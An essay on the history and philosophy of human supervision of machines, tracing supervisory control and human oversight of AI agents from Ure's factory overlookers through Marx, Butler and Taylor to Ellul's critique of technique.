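# Humans as Supervisors of Machines: The History and Philosophy of a Subordinate Role

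## What it means to supervise a machine and to be subordinate to it

In human supervision of machines, a machine does a task while a person directs it, watches it and steps in when it fails. Pilots supervise autopilots, operators supervise power stations, and a growing number of programmers and office workers supervise artificial intelligence (AI). The arrangement is older than the computer. In 1835, Andrew Ure, a Scottish writer on manufacturing, recommended it as the proper future of factory work. In the twentieth century, the French thinker Jacques Ellul deplored it as the work a technical society leaves to people.

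Automation is the use of a machine to do work, including making decisions, that a person did or could do. Definitions differ on whether a person must once have done the work. FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation authority's design standard, limits the term to functions that a human formerly carried out. A textbook chapter also called *Automation* quotes a broader definition that includes functions a person conceivably could carry out. The broader definition fits the subject better because people never did much of today's automated work, such as checking every card payment in a country for fraud as it happens.

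### The supervisor's five functions

Supervisory control means directing a process through an automated system that does the moment-to-moment work, instead of operating the process by hand. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did much to develop the idea. The term comes from an analogy with supervising office staff, according to Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*. A supervisor gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and then summarize the results. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff. In the strict sense, the computer must also close a control loop by itself, which means it measures the process through sensors, acts on it through valves or motors, and measures again without waiting for the person. The simplest case Sheridan and Hennessy give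 is an elevator operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the closing doors.

An operator on the night shift at a chemical plant is in charge of a reactor that has to stay near a certain temperature. A computer reads the thermometers and opens or closes the cooling valve many times a minute. Sheridan sorts the operator's part into five functions. The operator plans when she decides which batch to run first to fill the night's production order, how hot to run it, and at what point she would shut the reactor down. She teaches (or "instructs", in the 1984 wording) when she enters the target temperature, the sequence of steps and the alarm limits. While the batch runs, she monitors it, watching the readings and perhaps shifting the target by a degree, with the computer still in control. If the cooling cannot keep up, she intervenes by interrupting the automatic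 control, shutting off the feed by hand and starting the emergency procedure. Afterwards she learns that this recipe runs hot in summer and that she should start at a lower temperature next time.

The operator repeats these functions at different rates. She makes small adjustments constantly as part of monitoring. After intervening, she usually returns to teaching, because the computer needs new instructions. She applies what she has learned to her planning only at long intervals.

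Dividing supervision into five functions is a convention. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, lists a sixth, discovering that the machine has failed or finished. Sheridan's *Automation*, a short undated statement, makes diagnosing the problem a separate step. A person does not always perform every function. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that in a nuclear power station, automatic equipment inserts the boron rods in an extreme emergency, and the operators handle the follow-up and the lesser faults.

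*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) applies the scheme's five functions to a newer kind of machine, AI coding agents, which write and change software on their own under a programmer's supervision. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that the more such agents do by themselves, the less a person can monitor them without cancelling the benefit of delegating the work, so supervisors have to rely more on planning and teaching beforehand and on learning afterwards.

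Human oversight, a phrase now common in law and company policy, is narrower than supervisory control. It is the assigned task of monitoring an automated system in use and intervening to prevent or limit harm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also bases its definition on monitoring and intervening. It separates a task layer, where the AI system and its users do the job, from an oversight layer, where somebody checks how the job is going. In its hospital example, a radiologist who reads brain scans with an AI tool works in the task layer, and the senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses works in the oversight layer. The scheme also includes developers who retrain the system, but it divides these duties among several people. An individual overseer may therefore have had no part in planning the work or teaching the machine, because other people chose the goal, wrote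 the instructions and decided what would count as harm.

### In the loop and on the loop

A person is in the loop if the system's decision takes effect only after they act, and on the loop if the system acts by itself while they watch and can intervene. The loop was originally a circuit from sensor to controller to motor and back, which engineers could extend to pass through a person. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object that the systems that now decide on loans or benefits, for example, contain no such circuit, because information arrives from many places and the decision does not travel back to them. They also point out that a colleague who asks to be "kept in the loop" wants to be informed and does not normally expect to act. The phrase can therefore suggest that a person has control when they only receive information, and Wilson and colleagues compare its careless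 use to greenwashing.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) keeps the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" but defines them by what would happen if the person did nothing, rather than by where the person stands relative to the loop. If no decision would be made, the person is in the loop and their role is constitutive. If a decision would be made anyway, but the person could stop or change it, they are on the loop and their role is corrective. Older scales of "levels of automation", which rank systems by how much authority the machine has, treat these arrangements as neighbouring steps. In one, the computer acts if the human approves; in the next, it acts unless the human vetoes within a set time. The step is larger than it looks, because the operator's silence blocks the action in the first arrangement and allows it in the second.

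One person can be both a gate and a switch. If the plant computer waits for a key press before it starts a batch, the operator is a gate for the start, and once the batch is running she is a switch for the temperature. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes only if the driver confirms, picks its route unless the driver overrules it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to interfere. Even then, the driver may have adjusted the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand, which Baum and Laux also count as corrective control. They call it anticipatory, to distinguish it from going through the logs later (asynchronous) and from live watching (synchronous), which is the only one of the three that can change the individual decision.

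A harder case is the watcher who looks, finds nothing wrong and does nothing. If the rules require the watcher's signature, the output cannot go ahead without it, however routine signing has become. If they do not, the watcher's silence makes no causal difference to that particular output. Baum and Laux still do not call the watching idle, because the watcher would have corrected a faulty output.

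The second dimension of Baum and Laux's taxonomy is where the person's judgement comes from. A judge who weighs a computed risk score against the rest of the file could have formed a view without the score, which Baum and Laux call complementary intelligence. A surgeon who sees the boundaries between tissues only through a computer-generated overlay could not have formed the same view alone, which they call hybrid intelligence. The judge and the surgeon are both gates, but the same distinction applies to switches. An operator who watches a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard keeps an independent view of how the warehouse should run. An intensive-care clinician who has long used an early-warning system may check its alerts with a sense of danger that the alerts helped to form. This last combination seems the most awkward of the four for oversight, because a check is most useful when it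 is independent.

Baum and Laux reserve the name "human overseer" for someone who is systematically prepared to monitor and intervene, and who is placed where they can substantially reduce the risks. A position in the chain is therefore not enough, and an employee who clicks "approve" on everything does not qualify. This definition is less demanding than theories of meaningful human control, which also require that the system's behaviour respond to human reasons and that a person can fairly be held responsible for it.

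### Three ways of being subordinate

Gates and switches describe what a person can cause, but not who ranks above whom. A supervisor may be subordinate in any of three ways.

One way to be subordinate to a machine is to do only the tasks it leaves over. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, quoted in *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision*, found that the operator of an automated system is left with two general kinds of task, monitoring and taking over. Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 review of how people use and misuse automation blames designers and managers, who tend to turn the operator's roles into "by-products of the automation" when they automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance. The operator's tasks are then not chosen for how well a person would do them or whether a person would find them worth doing.

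Another way to be subordinate to a machine is to yield when the two of you disagree. A rule may require this, but more often, perhaps, people yield because a manager asks for a written explanation each time they depart from the computer's answer, or because they have stopped trusting their own judgement. *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) describes operators who over-trust a system because it has long performed well, and who then disregard their own experience and judgement. So we can tell little about who yields in practice from a person's formal right to override the machine, that is, to replace or cancel what it decided or did. Yielding may be sensible if the machine is right more often, but it is still subordination.

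The last form of subordination is serving ends that one had no part in setting. Sheridan and Hennessy describe planning as the setting of subgoals "relative to the given task goals", and in Sheridan's 1984 diagram of supervisory control the objectives come from outside. The plant operator decides how to fill the order, but someone else decides whether the plant should make the chemical at all. Here she is subordinate to her employer, and the machine is only her means of carrying out the employer's wishes. Most employees are in this position to some degree, but it matters for a supervisor of machines because it excludes her from what may be the last role left to people. Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, already saw computers starting to take over planning, and suggested that the one role finally left to people might be to decide what is good and what is not.

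The three do not always occur together, as is clear from comparing the jobs of a merchant ship's captain who has an autopilot, a machine minder in a spinning mill, and a clerk in a benefits office who must approve the computer's decisions before the letters go out.

| | Only leftover tasks? | Yields to the machine? | Serves ends set by others? | Gate or switch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captain | No | No | Partly | Gate for the course, switch for the steering |
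| Minder | Yes | Hardly | Yes | Mostly a switch |
| Clerk | Yes | Usually | Yes | Gate |

The captain has handed the steering to the autopilot but remains responsible for the navigation, the crew and the safety of the ship. If the autopilot holds a heading towards a fishing boat, the captain can disconnect it without having to justify the decision. The ship's owner, though, usually chooses the destination. The minder of a spinning machine works at the machine's pace, joining broken threads and clearing away fluff because the machine cannot. But the minder doesn't have to defer to the machine about whether a thread has broken, and mends it while the other spindles run on. The clerk's computer produces a decision on each file, and the clerk signs it because there is only a minute for each file and the manager queries every departure from the computer's decisions.

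The clerk in this example is subordinate in all three ways, but a person can be subordinate in one way and not another. If the clerk interviewed each applicant and assembled the evidence before the computer decided, the clerk would be doing skilled work rather than leftover tasks, but would still have to yield to the decision. If the mill were a cooperative whose members voted on what to make, the minder would still be doing leftover tasks, but the ends would be partly the minder's own. A captain who owns the ship and chooses the port is subordinate in none of the three ways.

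The clerk's position also sounds the strongest, since no letter goes out without the clerk's approval. Baum and Laux observe that when a process needs a person's act to run, that person is an actor within the process, a component of the machine's operational logic. The captain is only a switch in the steering, but has far more command over it than the clerk has over the letters. Moving a person from on the loop to in the loop therefore does not by itself give them more command.

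### Superior or servant

The field's vocabulary mostly places the supervisor above the machine. *Embodied Supervision* (2024) describes people as being "promoted" from operator to supervisor. In his essay on man-machine systems, Sheridan calls the remote-controlled robot a "slave" and compares its supervisor to the boss of a human subordinate. But Sheridan, one of the founders of the subject, also thought this relation could reverse. A few pages later, he warns that the operator may not understand what the machine is about to do, may come to feel dependent on it and inferior to it, may begin to feel enslaved by it, and may abandon responsibility for what it does. He presents these as risks and gives no figures on how common they are.

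The comparison with a boss is weak in ways that help explain how a supervisor can be subordinate to a machine. A manager can ask whether a subordinate sees why something matters and can clear up a misunderstanding by talking, but Baum and colleagues note that conversation is not guaranteed to change how an AI agent is disposed to act. Sheridan and Hennessy say that the supervisor of a complex system always sees and acts through the computer and cannot be aware of everything that happens in it. The supervisor therefore depends on the computer much as a boss would depend on an assistant who supplied every report. The comparison also implies that the supervisor has an office boss's usual powers to choose the assignment, send back the result or find another subordinate. The night operator at the chemical plant may have little more than a stop button, and she may be blamed if she presses it too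 late. Gaube and colleagues think oversight fails most gravely when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the agency to do it.

A supervisor can therefore be a machine's superior or its servant, and neither the person's job title nor their role in the loop determines which. The captain and the clerk both supervise a machine, but the captain commands it while the clerk works for it. The question in both Ure's mills and an office full of AI agents is when supervising a machine puts a person above it and when below it.

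## The factory-era case for turning workers into overlookers of machines

Aristotle imagined tools that work by themselves while explaining what a slave is in Book I of the *Politics*. He writes that some instruments are lifeless and others are living. For a ship's pilot, the rudder is a lifeless instrument and the look-out man a living one. He calls a slave a living instrument of the household. But if every tool could do its own work, he writes, so that the shuttle wove and the plectrum played the lyre by themselves, master craftsmen would not need servants and masters would not need slaves.

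Aristotle considers what the masters need but does not ask what the servants would do instead. By the 1830s, steam-driven looms threw their own shuttles, yet Andrew Ure estimated that Britain's textile mills employed more than 600,000 people. Many of them looked after the machines, which put them in much the same position as Aristotle's look-out man, who only watches and is still somebody else's instrument.

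### Ure's argument

In *The Philosophy of Manufactures* (1835), Ure argued that looking after machines was the right job for factory workers. He had spent several months touring the mills of Lancashire, Cheshire and Derbyshire, where the owners welcomed him warmly, and he took their side.

Ure argues that the more skilled a worker is, the more "self-willed and intractable" he tends to become. A factory is a chain of machines driven by one engine, so one person's irregular work can do great damage to the whole. A mill hand who prepares the cotton badly spoils it for everyone further down the chain, whereas a hand-loom weaver who takes an afternoon off delays only his own cloth. Ure writes that when a process needs a practised and steady hand, manufacturers take it away from the "cunning workman" as soon as they can and give it to a mechanism that regulates itself so well that a child can superintend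 it. He concludes that the manufacturer's main aim is to reduce the workers' task to "vigilance and dexterity", and he expects "mere overlookers of machines" to replace skilled labour eventually.

In the mills, an overlooker was usually a foreman, who could dismiss people for inattention. Ure's overlooker of machines has the foreman's title but not his authority. Of the five functions that Thomas Sheridan later assigned to a supervisor, this worker performs two: he monitors the machine and intervenes a little, such as by joining a broken thread. The master plans the work, and the engineer who builds and sets the machine teaches it.

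Ure also thought the change was good for the workers. He argued that the attendant of a power loom had almost nothing to do and earned steady wages in a dry building, while hand-loom weavers, according to a Manchester doctor he quoted, worked sixteen or eighteen hours a day in cellars and garrets for very little pay. A worker who moved from one machine to another also avoided spending his life on a single task, such as putting heads on pins. The comparison with the hand-loom weavers has some force because they were very poor, but their poverty was partly caused by competition from the power loom.

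### Reliability, cost and discipline

Reliability, cost and discipline are separate reasons that support different conclusions, but Ure treats them as supporting the same one.

Ure's best argument that machines are more reliable than workers comes from slubbing, a step in making woollen yarn still done by hand in otherwise mechanized mills. A slubber who came back late from the beer-shop would drive his frame faster than the children who fed it could follow, and would beat them with a wooden rod when they fell behind. A machine would work more steadily and spare the children these beatings. This supports mechanizing slubbing, but it has no bearing on how much the person beside the machine should know. If a single fault can damage the whole mill, the owner has a reason to want someone there who understands it. Ure's own definition of a factory has the workers tending the machines "with assiduous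 skill".

Ure's account of watching also has a problem. Vigilance is half of what remains of the overlooker's job, yet he reports with approval that a spinner had read several books while his machine ran, and he thought the attendants in a Derby lace factory had enough leisure to study all the sciences. Either the spinner was neglecting a machine that needed watching, or the machine did not need watching, in which case it is unclear why the mill paid him to watch it.

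Ure cites a mill owner near Stockport who expected a new spinning machine to save him £50 a week by replacing nearly forty men at about 25 shillings each. Forty times 25 shillings is £50, so the figure is the men's wages without the price of the machines deducted. Ure also writes that every improvement in machinery aims to do away with human labour altogether or to make it cheaper. Even if the figure were correct, an owner who cared only about cost would keep the overlooker only until a machine could do the overlooking.

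Discipline is the reason that best fits Ure's conclusion. The machine in the Stockport example was the self-acting mule. An ordinary mule had a carriage that rolled out to stretch and twist the thread and rolled back to wind it up, and the winding still took a skilled man. During a strike in the towns around Hyde, several owners asked a Manchester engineering firm for a mule that could wind by itself. Richard Roberts, a partner in the firm, produced it within a few months, and the workers called it the Iron Man. By the end of 1834, it was running in more than sixty mills. Ure drew the moral that when capital enlists science, "the refractory hand of labour will always be taught docility".

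In the argument from discipline, the problem with skilled workers is that they can stop the mill, however well they spin. An owner who wants to end that power has a reason to remove the need for their skill even where they use it perfectly, because he can quickly replace workers who need little training. The argument therefore supports the whole of Ure's conclusion, but only from the owner's point of view. A spinner who refuses to work beside an unguarded belt is also intractable, and whether that is a fault depends on whose interests are considered.

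Ure's own evidence suggests that owners could also get steady work by paying skilled workers well. He asked one of the best-informed manufacturers why fine spinners still earned so much when others wanted their jobs. The manufacturer replied that a small saving in wages mattered less to him than contentment, and that a spinner who thought of his place as a fortune for life would do his utmost to keep it. The economic historian William Lazonick showed in 1979 that adult men, backed by a strong union, went on minding self-acting mules for generations, although Ure had expected the Iron Man to drive them out.

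### Marx's reply

In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Marx calls Ure the Pindar of the automatic factory, after the Greek poet who wrote odes to victorious athletes. He thought Ure's book expressed the spirit of the factory perfectly, partly because Ure naively printed its contradictions. For example, Ure insists that science always makes labour docile, then is indignant that people accuse science of helping rich capitalists harass the poor.

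Ure's most important contradiction here is between two definitions of the factory that he gives almost side by side. In the first, many kinds of workers cooperate in tending a system of machines. In the second, the factory is a "vast automaton" of mechanical and intellectual organs, all subordinate to a self-regulating moving force. Marx points out that the first definition makes the workers the subject and the machinery the object they act on, while the second makes the automaton the subject and the workers its conscious organs. He thinks the first could fit any large-scale use of machinery, but the second fits only its use by capital.

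This distinction shows that Ure takes the automaton for granted when he calls the skilled worker a less fit "component of a mechanical system". If the workers were the subject, one could equally ask whether the mechanical system was fit for them.

Marx also denies that overlooking was restful. An idle machine earns nothing, so the owner wants to run it as long and as fast as possible. He quotes a cotton magnate who said that a labourer who lays down his spade makes eighteen pence of capital useless, while a worker who leaves the mill makes £100,000 useless. Marx then quotes Aristotle on the shuttles and remarks that the ancients did not understand that machinery is the surest means of lengthening the working day. When Parliament limited the hours, owners ran the machines faster and gave each person more of them. In 1863, a member of Parliament speaking for workers' delegates reported that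 one person now minded three looms, and fairly often four, whereas one person with two helpers had once minded two.

Those delegates were arguing for a cause, but a mill owner's experiment supports the same conclusion. In April 1844, Robert Gardner cut the day in his two Preston factories from twelve hours to eleven. Other masters had said that their workers could hardly be more vigilant than they already were. In Gardner's weaving department, where the machines ran no faster than before, average weekly earnings still rose slightly, from 10s. 1½d. to 10s. 3½d. Marx inferred that the weavers produced more in eleven hours than they had in twelve, entirely by working more steadily and wasting less time. The experiment covered only one firm over a few months, but its result is hard to reconcile with Ure's description of an attendant who has almost nothing to do.

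James Nasmyth, the inventor of the steam hammer, told a commission on trade unions that his mechanics no longer had to work themselves but only "to superintend the beautiful labour of the machine", which any boy could do. He had brought in the machines because of strikes, and had cut his adult workforce from 1,500 to 750 while raising his profits. Marx thought the lighter work could itself become a kind of torture for the mechanics who stayed, because the machine made their work uninteresting without freeing them from it.

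### Linkages and watchmen

In *The Fragment on Machines*, a passage from the 1857–58 notebooks known as the *Grundrisse*, Marx describes the supervisor of machines twice, and the two descriptions seem to conflict. He did not object to supervising machines as such.

In Marx's earlier description, the machinery is an automaton much like Ure's, and the workers are merely its "conscious linkages". They pass the machine's action on to the raw material, supervise the machine and guard against interruptions. Its movement determines theirs, and because they don't understand the science that makes it run, that science acts on them as an alien power. Some pages later, Marx describes the human being as a "watchman and regulator" who steps to the side of production instead of being its chief actor. He connects this change with the free development of individuals.

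The linkage and the watchman both supervise, so much of the difference between them lies in what happens to the time that machines save. Suppose that mill workers need six hours of a twelve-hour day to produce the equivalent of their own living, and spend the other six producing for the owner, which Marx calls surplus labour. New machinery then cuts the necessary six hours to three. If the owner keeps the twelve-hour day, he gets nine hours of surplus labour and the workers gain no time. If the workers controlled the surplus, they could go home after six hours, having spent three on their own needs and three on common ones such as new machines. Marx quotes an 1821 pamphlet that calls a nation truly wealthy when its working day is six hours rather than twelve, and he argues that the mass of workers must "themselves appropriate their own surplus labour".

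Marx writes that free time would also change the watchman. After having time for science and art, he would return to production as a different person, with society's accumulated knowledge in his head. He would then understand the process he regulates, unlike the worker who is only a linkage in the machine. The machinery doesn't prevent this, because machines are not capital by nature, just as gold is not money by nature. The spinner in Ure's mill who read books while tending his mule had a little of this leisure, but only as long as the owner chose not to give him a second machine.

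Marx is less convincing on how workers would go from being linkages in the machinery to being its watchmen. He thought capital was undermining itself, because it measures wealth by labour time while reducing the labour time that production needs as far as it can. Scholars disagree about how seriously to take this argument, which Marx never published. *On the origins of Marx's general intellect* reports that the notebooks containing it, the *Grundrisse*, were first printed in Moscow in 1939, and that the passage got its usual title from an Italian journal in 1964. The Italian philosopher Antonio Negri called the *Grundrisse* the summit of Marx's revolutionary thought. More recent admirers, such as Paolo Virno and Paul Mason, read the passage as a forecast of an economy in which knowledge is the main productive force.

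Spence, in *Marx against Marx*, considers the "Fragment on Machines" a failed thought experiment. "General intellect", the phrase that many admirers build on, occurs only once in it, and its real subject is fixed capital (machinery and plant). Spence objects that Marx here treats value as if production alone created it, whereas in *Capital* it also depends on exchange. He also objects that the workers do nothing to bring about their own liberation. In the Fragment, machinery grows until the system breaks down, and the workers take over what is left. In *Capital*, by contrast, workers have a history and a politics, and laws limiting the working day help bring about change.

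Spence seems to be right about the prediction, since machinery has grown enormously and most people who supervise it still work for wages. But the comparison between the linkage and the watchman relies only on the point that the same job of watching can bring a person more free time or more machines to watch, depending on who decides, and not on the theory of value.

Scholars also dispute how Marx expected machinery to affect workers' skill. Harry Braverman, whose *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) made deskilling a central topic in the study of work, held that Marx did not expect machinery to make workers generally more competent under capitalism. Adler (1990), in *Marx, Machines, and Skill*, proposes that Marx may have expected skill to rise in the long run. Modern industry keeps changing its methods, so it needs people who can do different kinds of work, and Marx noticed that it was already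 producing technical schools. Adler admits that Marx thought this schooling insufficient. If this reading is correct, Ure mistook a passing stage for the final one, though that depends on the later evidence on skill. Adler adds that many automated jobs combine long training with boredom. People in such jobs might reasonably want shorter hours more than interesting work, which is close to what Marx hoped for the watchman.

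### Butler and Taylor

In Marx's account, the machine always serves an owner. Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) raises the possibility that the owner is a servant too. Its chapters called "The Book of the Machines" summarize a treatise that persuaded the people of an imaginary country to destroy most of their machinery. The treatise argues that machines "serve that they may rule". It considers the usual reassurance that people will remain the masters because they can scrap any machine that fails to serve them, and replies that this is how machines improve. People scrap the worse engine and build a better one, and meanwhile large numbers of stokers, miners and coal merchants spend their lives keeping the engines supplied with fuel.

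Butler also includes a rival treatise, in which machines are only extra limbs for human beings, and he does not settle the matter. The idea that machines rule is weak if taken literally, because machines have no wishes, but a person can still serve them. A mill owner sets the hours and the speed for his overlookers, and he probably thinks of himself as the master of the machinery. He can stop any one of his spinning mules whenever he likes, but he still depends on machines, because his competitors would ruin him if he gave up mules altogether.

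Frederick Taylor, an American engineer, wrote in *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911) that the man had been first in the past, but "in the future the system must be first". His system was a set of methods that did not require a machine. Managers studied a job, worked out the best way to do it and told the worker each step. In his most famous example, a labourer he called Schmidt loaded pig iron by hand at a steelworks, lifting and resting when the supervisor told him to. Taylor reported that Schmidt's daily load rose from about twelve and a half tons to about forty-seven, for some 60 per cent more pay. Historians have since found that he embellished the story.

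Ure wanted to move the worker's skill into a machine, and Taylor moved it into the managers' instructions. Taylor denied that this made people unimportant, and wrote that a good system's first object was to develop first-class men. His remark about the system was aimed at gifted leaders as well as labourers, because he believed that ordinary people, properly organized, would outdo any great man who relied on personal management. Taylor took the subordinate role further than Ure did, because the master of Ure's mill still controlled the machinery, while Taylor's manager has to follow the method too. This helps explain why Jacques Ellul, who criticized method in general and not only machines, later took an interest in Taylor.

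## Ellul's account of why technique leaves people only the task of watching

Jacques Ellul (1912–1994) was a French sociologist and lay pastor who taught law at Bordeaux and had taken part in the Resistance. In *The Technological Society* (1954), he argued that modern societies were removing people from every operation that matters and leaving them to watch it. Andrew Ure had hoped for something like this in the cotton mills, but Ellul described it as a loss of freedom, although some of his sentences, read alone, sound as if he agreed with Ure. The French original attracted little attention, and Ellul became better known in the United States, where the English translation came out in 1964.

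### Technique and its autonomy

By "technique", Ellul means "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency", at a given stage of development, in every field of human activity. Machines are only a small part of it. Filing systems, training courses and advertising campaigns are also techniques, as was Frederick Taylor's method of loading pig iron, although Schmidt used only his hands. Elwell (2026), in *Technique and Control*, divides technique into physical technology, organization and a goal-oriented way of thinking. He connects it with the German sociologist Max Weber's idea of rationalization, in which people act less from habit, feeling or belief and more from a calculation of means.

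"Absolute efficiency" is too strong if taken literally, since technical societies also produce a great deal that does not work. Hanks and Hanks (2015), in *From Technological Autonomy to Technological Bluff*, suggest a weaker reading, in which efficiency is the reason people give for adopting a technique, whether or not it delivers. This reading is enough for Ellul's purposes, because an office that brings in a useless system in the name of efficiency still makes its clerks follow it.

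Ellul observes that people who share a technique hardly need to understand one another. A surgeon and her assistants who know an operation can perform it without speaking, and an aircraft's crew follow the same instruments whatever they think of each other. This is convenient, but it also makes discussion unnecessary, because each person knows what to do from the method or the instruments.

Ellul argues that technique is autonomous, or self-governing. He begins with Taylor, who treated an industrial plant as a "closed organism" and an end in itself, leaving others to decide what it makes and why. His next example is the police. A force works most efficiently when nobody restrains it, so its officers come to judge methods by their results instead of their legality. In the last stage, the legislature passes a law that frees the police from its control. Ellul thinks the same thing happens everywhere,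 so that politics, economics and morality no longer decide which techniques people develop, and only the laws of nature still set limits.

The American political theorist Langdon Winner took the idea of autonomous technology from Ellul, and in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) he points out how strange it is. In Immanuel Kant's philosophy, a will is autonomous when it gives itself moral laws. Calling technology autonomous means that nothing outside it governs it, not even the human will, the obvious candidate. Ellul accepts this consequence and writes that human autonomy cannot survive beside technical autonomy.

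Ellul often writes that technique tolerates, demands and pursues things. Methods have no will of their own, so critics accuse him of turning an abstraction into a person. Winner replies that social scientists write about "society" and "bureaucracy" in the same way. He adds that the image suits people who have put so much of their lives into their methods that they can hardly move without them. This fairly defends "technique" as a name for a pattern, but a full explanation must also identify who does the demanding. In the police example, the officers do. Each has to deliver results and uses whatever methods deliver them. Nobody's job includes asking what the force is for, so the outcome can come about without any officer intending it.

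### The catalyst, the watcher and the boxer's manager

Ellul's passage about watching, under the heading "The Autonomy of Technique", starts with invention. He argues that new techniques arise mostly from combinations of existing ones, so any one person contributes less and less. He compares the inventor first to a catalyst, which speeds up a chemical reaction without entering into the product. He prefers a second comparison, to a slug that starts a slot machine and then takes no further part.

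Ellul expects industrial technique to replace the factory worker's effort completely before long, and thinks it would happen sooner if capitalism did not stand in the way. Once the machine does the work, the worker will have "merely to watch it and to repair it when it breaks down", taking no more part than a boxer's manager takes in a prize fight. Ellul insists that this is realistic. Tabulating machines already sort and add up an office's data by themselves. By 1952 the automatic pilot, which until shortly before could only hold a straight course, was taking off and landing in certain supersonic aircraft. These machines close their own control loops, an ability Ellul calls feedback, and leave people only the job of inspection.

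Ellul is certain that people must be taken out of the circuit, and he gives two reasons. The first is that freeing people from toil is an ideal in itself. The second, which he develops at length, is that a technical operation has to reach its result with mathematical precision, and every human intervention brings in error and unpredictability. Education does not cure this, he says, because people get tired and discouraged, and their feelings affect their choices. A machine with feedback can reach the result without them. He concludes that people and technique combine happily "only if man has no responsibility", and that people must have "nothing decisive to perform" in technical operations. By responsibility he seems to mean room to choose rather than liability to blame, because he adds that a person who has it will always be tempted to make unpredictable choices.

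Where machines cannot replace people, Ellul says, the aim is to make the human being "capitulate", that is, adapt to the technique and keep personal feelings out of it. His example is the jet pilot, who is ideally about thirty-five, calm and settled, without much initiative, and flies his aircraft the way a good civil servant goes to the office. Ellul repeats the story of a test pilot who had to give up the profession because his wife wept with joy every evening when he came home, which made him think about accidents. Doctors whirled candidates in centrifuges until they blacked out, and regarded the effects as "biological weaknesses". In the same years, the philosopher Günther Anders was writing about people's shame at being less perfect than their machines.

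The pilot is an important case because he still has a great deal to decide, in the ordinary sense of the word, but his selection and training are supposed to remove anything personal from the way he decides. So in Ellul's argument, either the machine does the work while the person watches, or the person does the work as a machine would.

### How a critic comes to sound like an advocate

Several of these sentences read like recommendations out of context. A speaker at an automation conference could quote Ellul accurately as saying that people must have nothing decisive to do because they are the source of error, and still reverse his meaning by presenting it as advice.

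The "must" in that sentence holds if efficiency is the only standard, and Ellul repeatedly attributes that standard to technique. He writes that imprecision is "intolerable to technique" and that prevailing over the human being is a matter of life or death "for technique". He also speaks in other people's voices, as when he says that any technical man who understands the situation has to agree with certain opinions taken from the journalist Robert Jungk, such as that the individual is a brake on progress. He then notes that one telephone call in ten reaches a wrong number through human error, and exclaims at what an excellent use this is of so perfect an apparatus. The remark is sarcastic, though an engineer could take it at face value.

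Elsewhere in the passage, Ellul is openly critical. He cites a sociologist of war who thought that societies with too many young men and too little for them to do become ready to fight, and he advises readers to remember this when they boast of needing fewer workers. At the end of the chapter, he says he has been sketching "the psychology of the tyrant", which suggests that he is not recommending what he describes.

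In his foreword to the American edition, Ellul calls technology the most dangerous form of determinism in the modern world and says it is taking away people's freedom. He describes the book as "a call to the sleeper to awake". Forsberg (2024), in *Being Human in a Tech. Society*, reads Ellul's whole work as an effort to help people see their enslavement to technology and find a way out.

Ellul says in his preface that he does not intend to make ethical judgements on technique, and in the later foreword he denies that he set out to show that technique is bad. These disclaimers are some evidence that he was a neutral forecaster, but he also concedes in the 1954 preface that an author's point of view inevitably appears. John Wilkinson, who translated the book, thought that no reader could doubt where Ellul's sympathies lay. Wilkinson also warned that Ellul's ironic, theatrical manner "must drive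 the literal-minded reader mad".

Ellul's account is probably best understood through his own comparison of himself to a physician caught in an epidemic, who has to describe its probable course with a clear head although he is in danger himself. He adds that he does not mean to call technique a disease, only to explain why he offers a diagnosis before a treatment. Predicting where technique will lead does not mean that he approves of it.

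### Testing the argument

Ellul's argument begins with the claim that technical operations need exact and predictable results. Some do, such as landing a supersonic aircraft, but others can be efficient without being exact. An insurance company makes a steady profit without predicting any individual accident. Companies now give programming work to AI agents whose output nobody can predict line by line, because the agents are fast and cheap and testing catches enough of their mistakes. Ellul partly recognizes this when he writes that the perfect technique is the most adaptable one. An organization that tolerates unpredictable machines because they are efficient can tolerate unpredictable people for the same reason. Whether to remove the person then depends on the costs and error rates in each job, so no general rule follows.

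The claim that people are the source of error is weaker. Callers do dial wrong numbers, but the telephone exchange exists to serve them, and removing them would end the service along with the errors. Machines also err, and their regularity can make the error worse. If the thermometer in a chemical reactor sticks at a low reading, the feedback loop reduces the cooling and the reactor heats up, while the display still shows a batch that is slightly too cold. People also design the loop, so removing the operator leaves the designer's mistakes in place, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge later stressed.

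Ellul takes such a case from Sigfried Giedion's history of mechanization. Dough is a living substance and did not fit the machines' schedule, so the first mechanized bakeries needed more precautions and more workers than the old ones. Ellul stresses that manufacturers then tried to change the bread to suit the machines, and succeeded in the end only because the public's taste changed as well. This is good evidence that people adapt to techniques, but poor evidence that the machines did the job better, since they were now making a different kind of bread.

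Unpredictable choices sometimes save a system. In July 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart and disabled all three hydraulic systems that moved the aircraft's control surfaces. The crew had no procedure for this, because the designers had thought it practically impossible. An instructor travelling as a passenger helped the pilots work out how to steer by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines. Of the 296 people on board, 184 survived the crash landing at Sioux City, Iowa. A pilot without much initiative might have saved nobody. Eliminating human variability can prevent rescues like this one, and Ellul's technician leaves that loss out of the calculation. One rescue does not prove that people make systems safer on average, and tired or confused crews have caused many accidents.

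The argument is weakest in concluding that people will have nothing decisive to do. Ellul's worker repairs the machine when it breaks down, and production then depends on whether he can find the fault. More depends on him as engineers connect their machines more closely. Winner notes that one failed link in a large technical system can stop the whole system or throw it into chaos. He calls this condition apraxia, after the medical term for an inability to coordinate one's movements, and cites the 1965 blackout on the American East Coast as an example.

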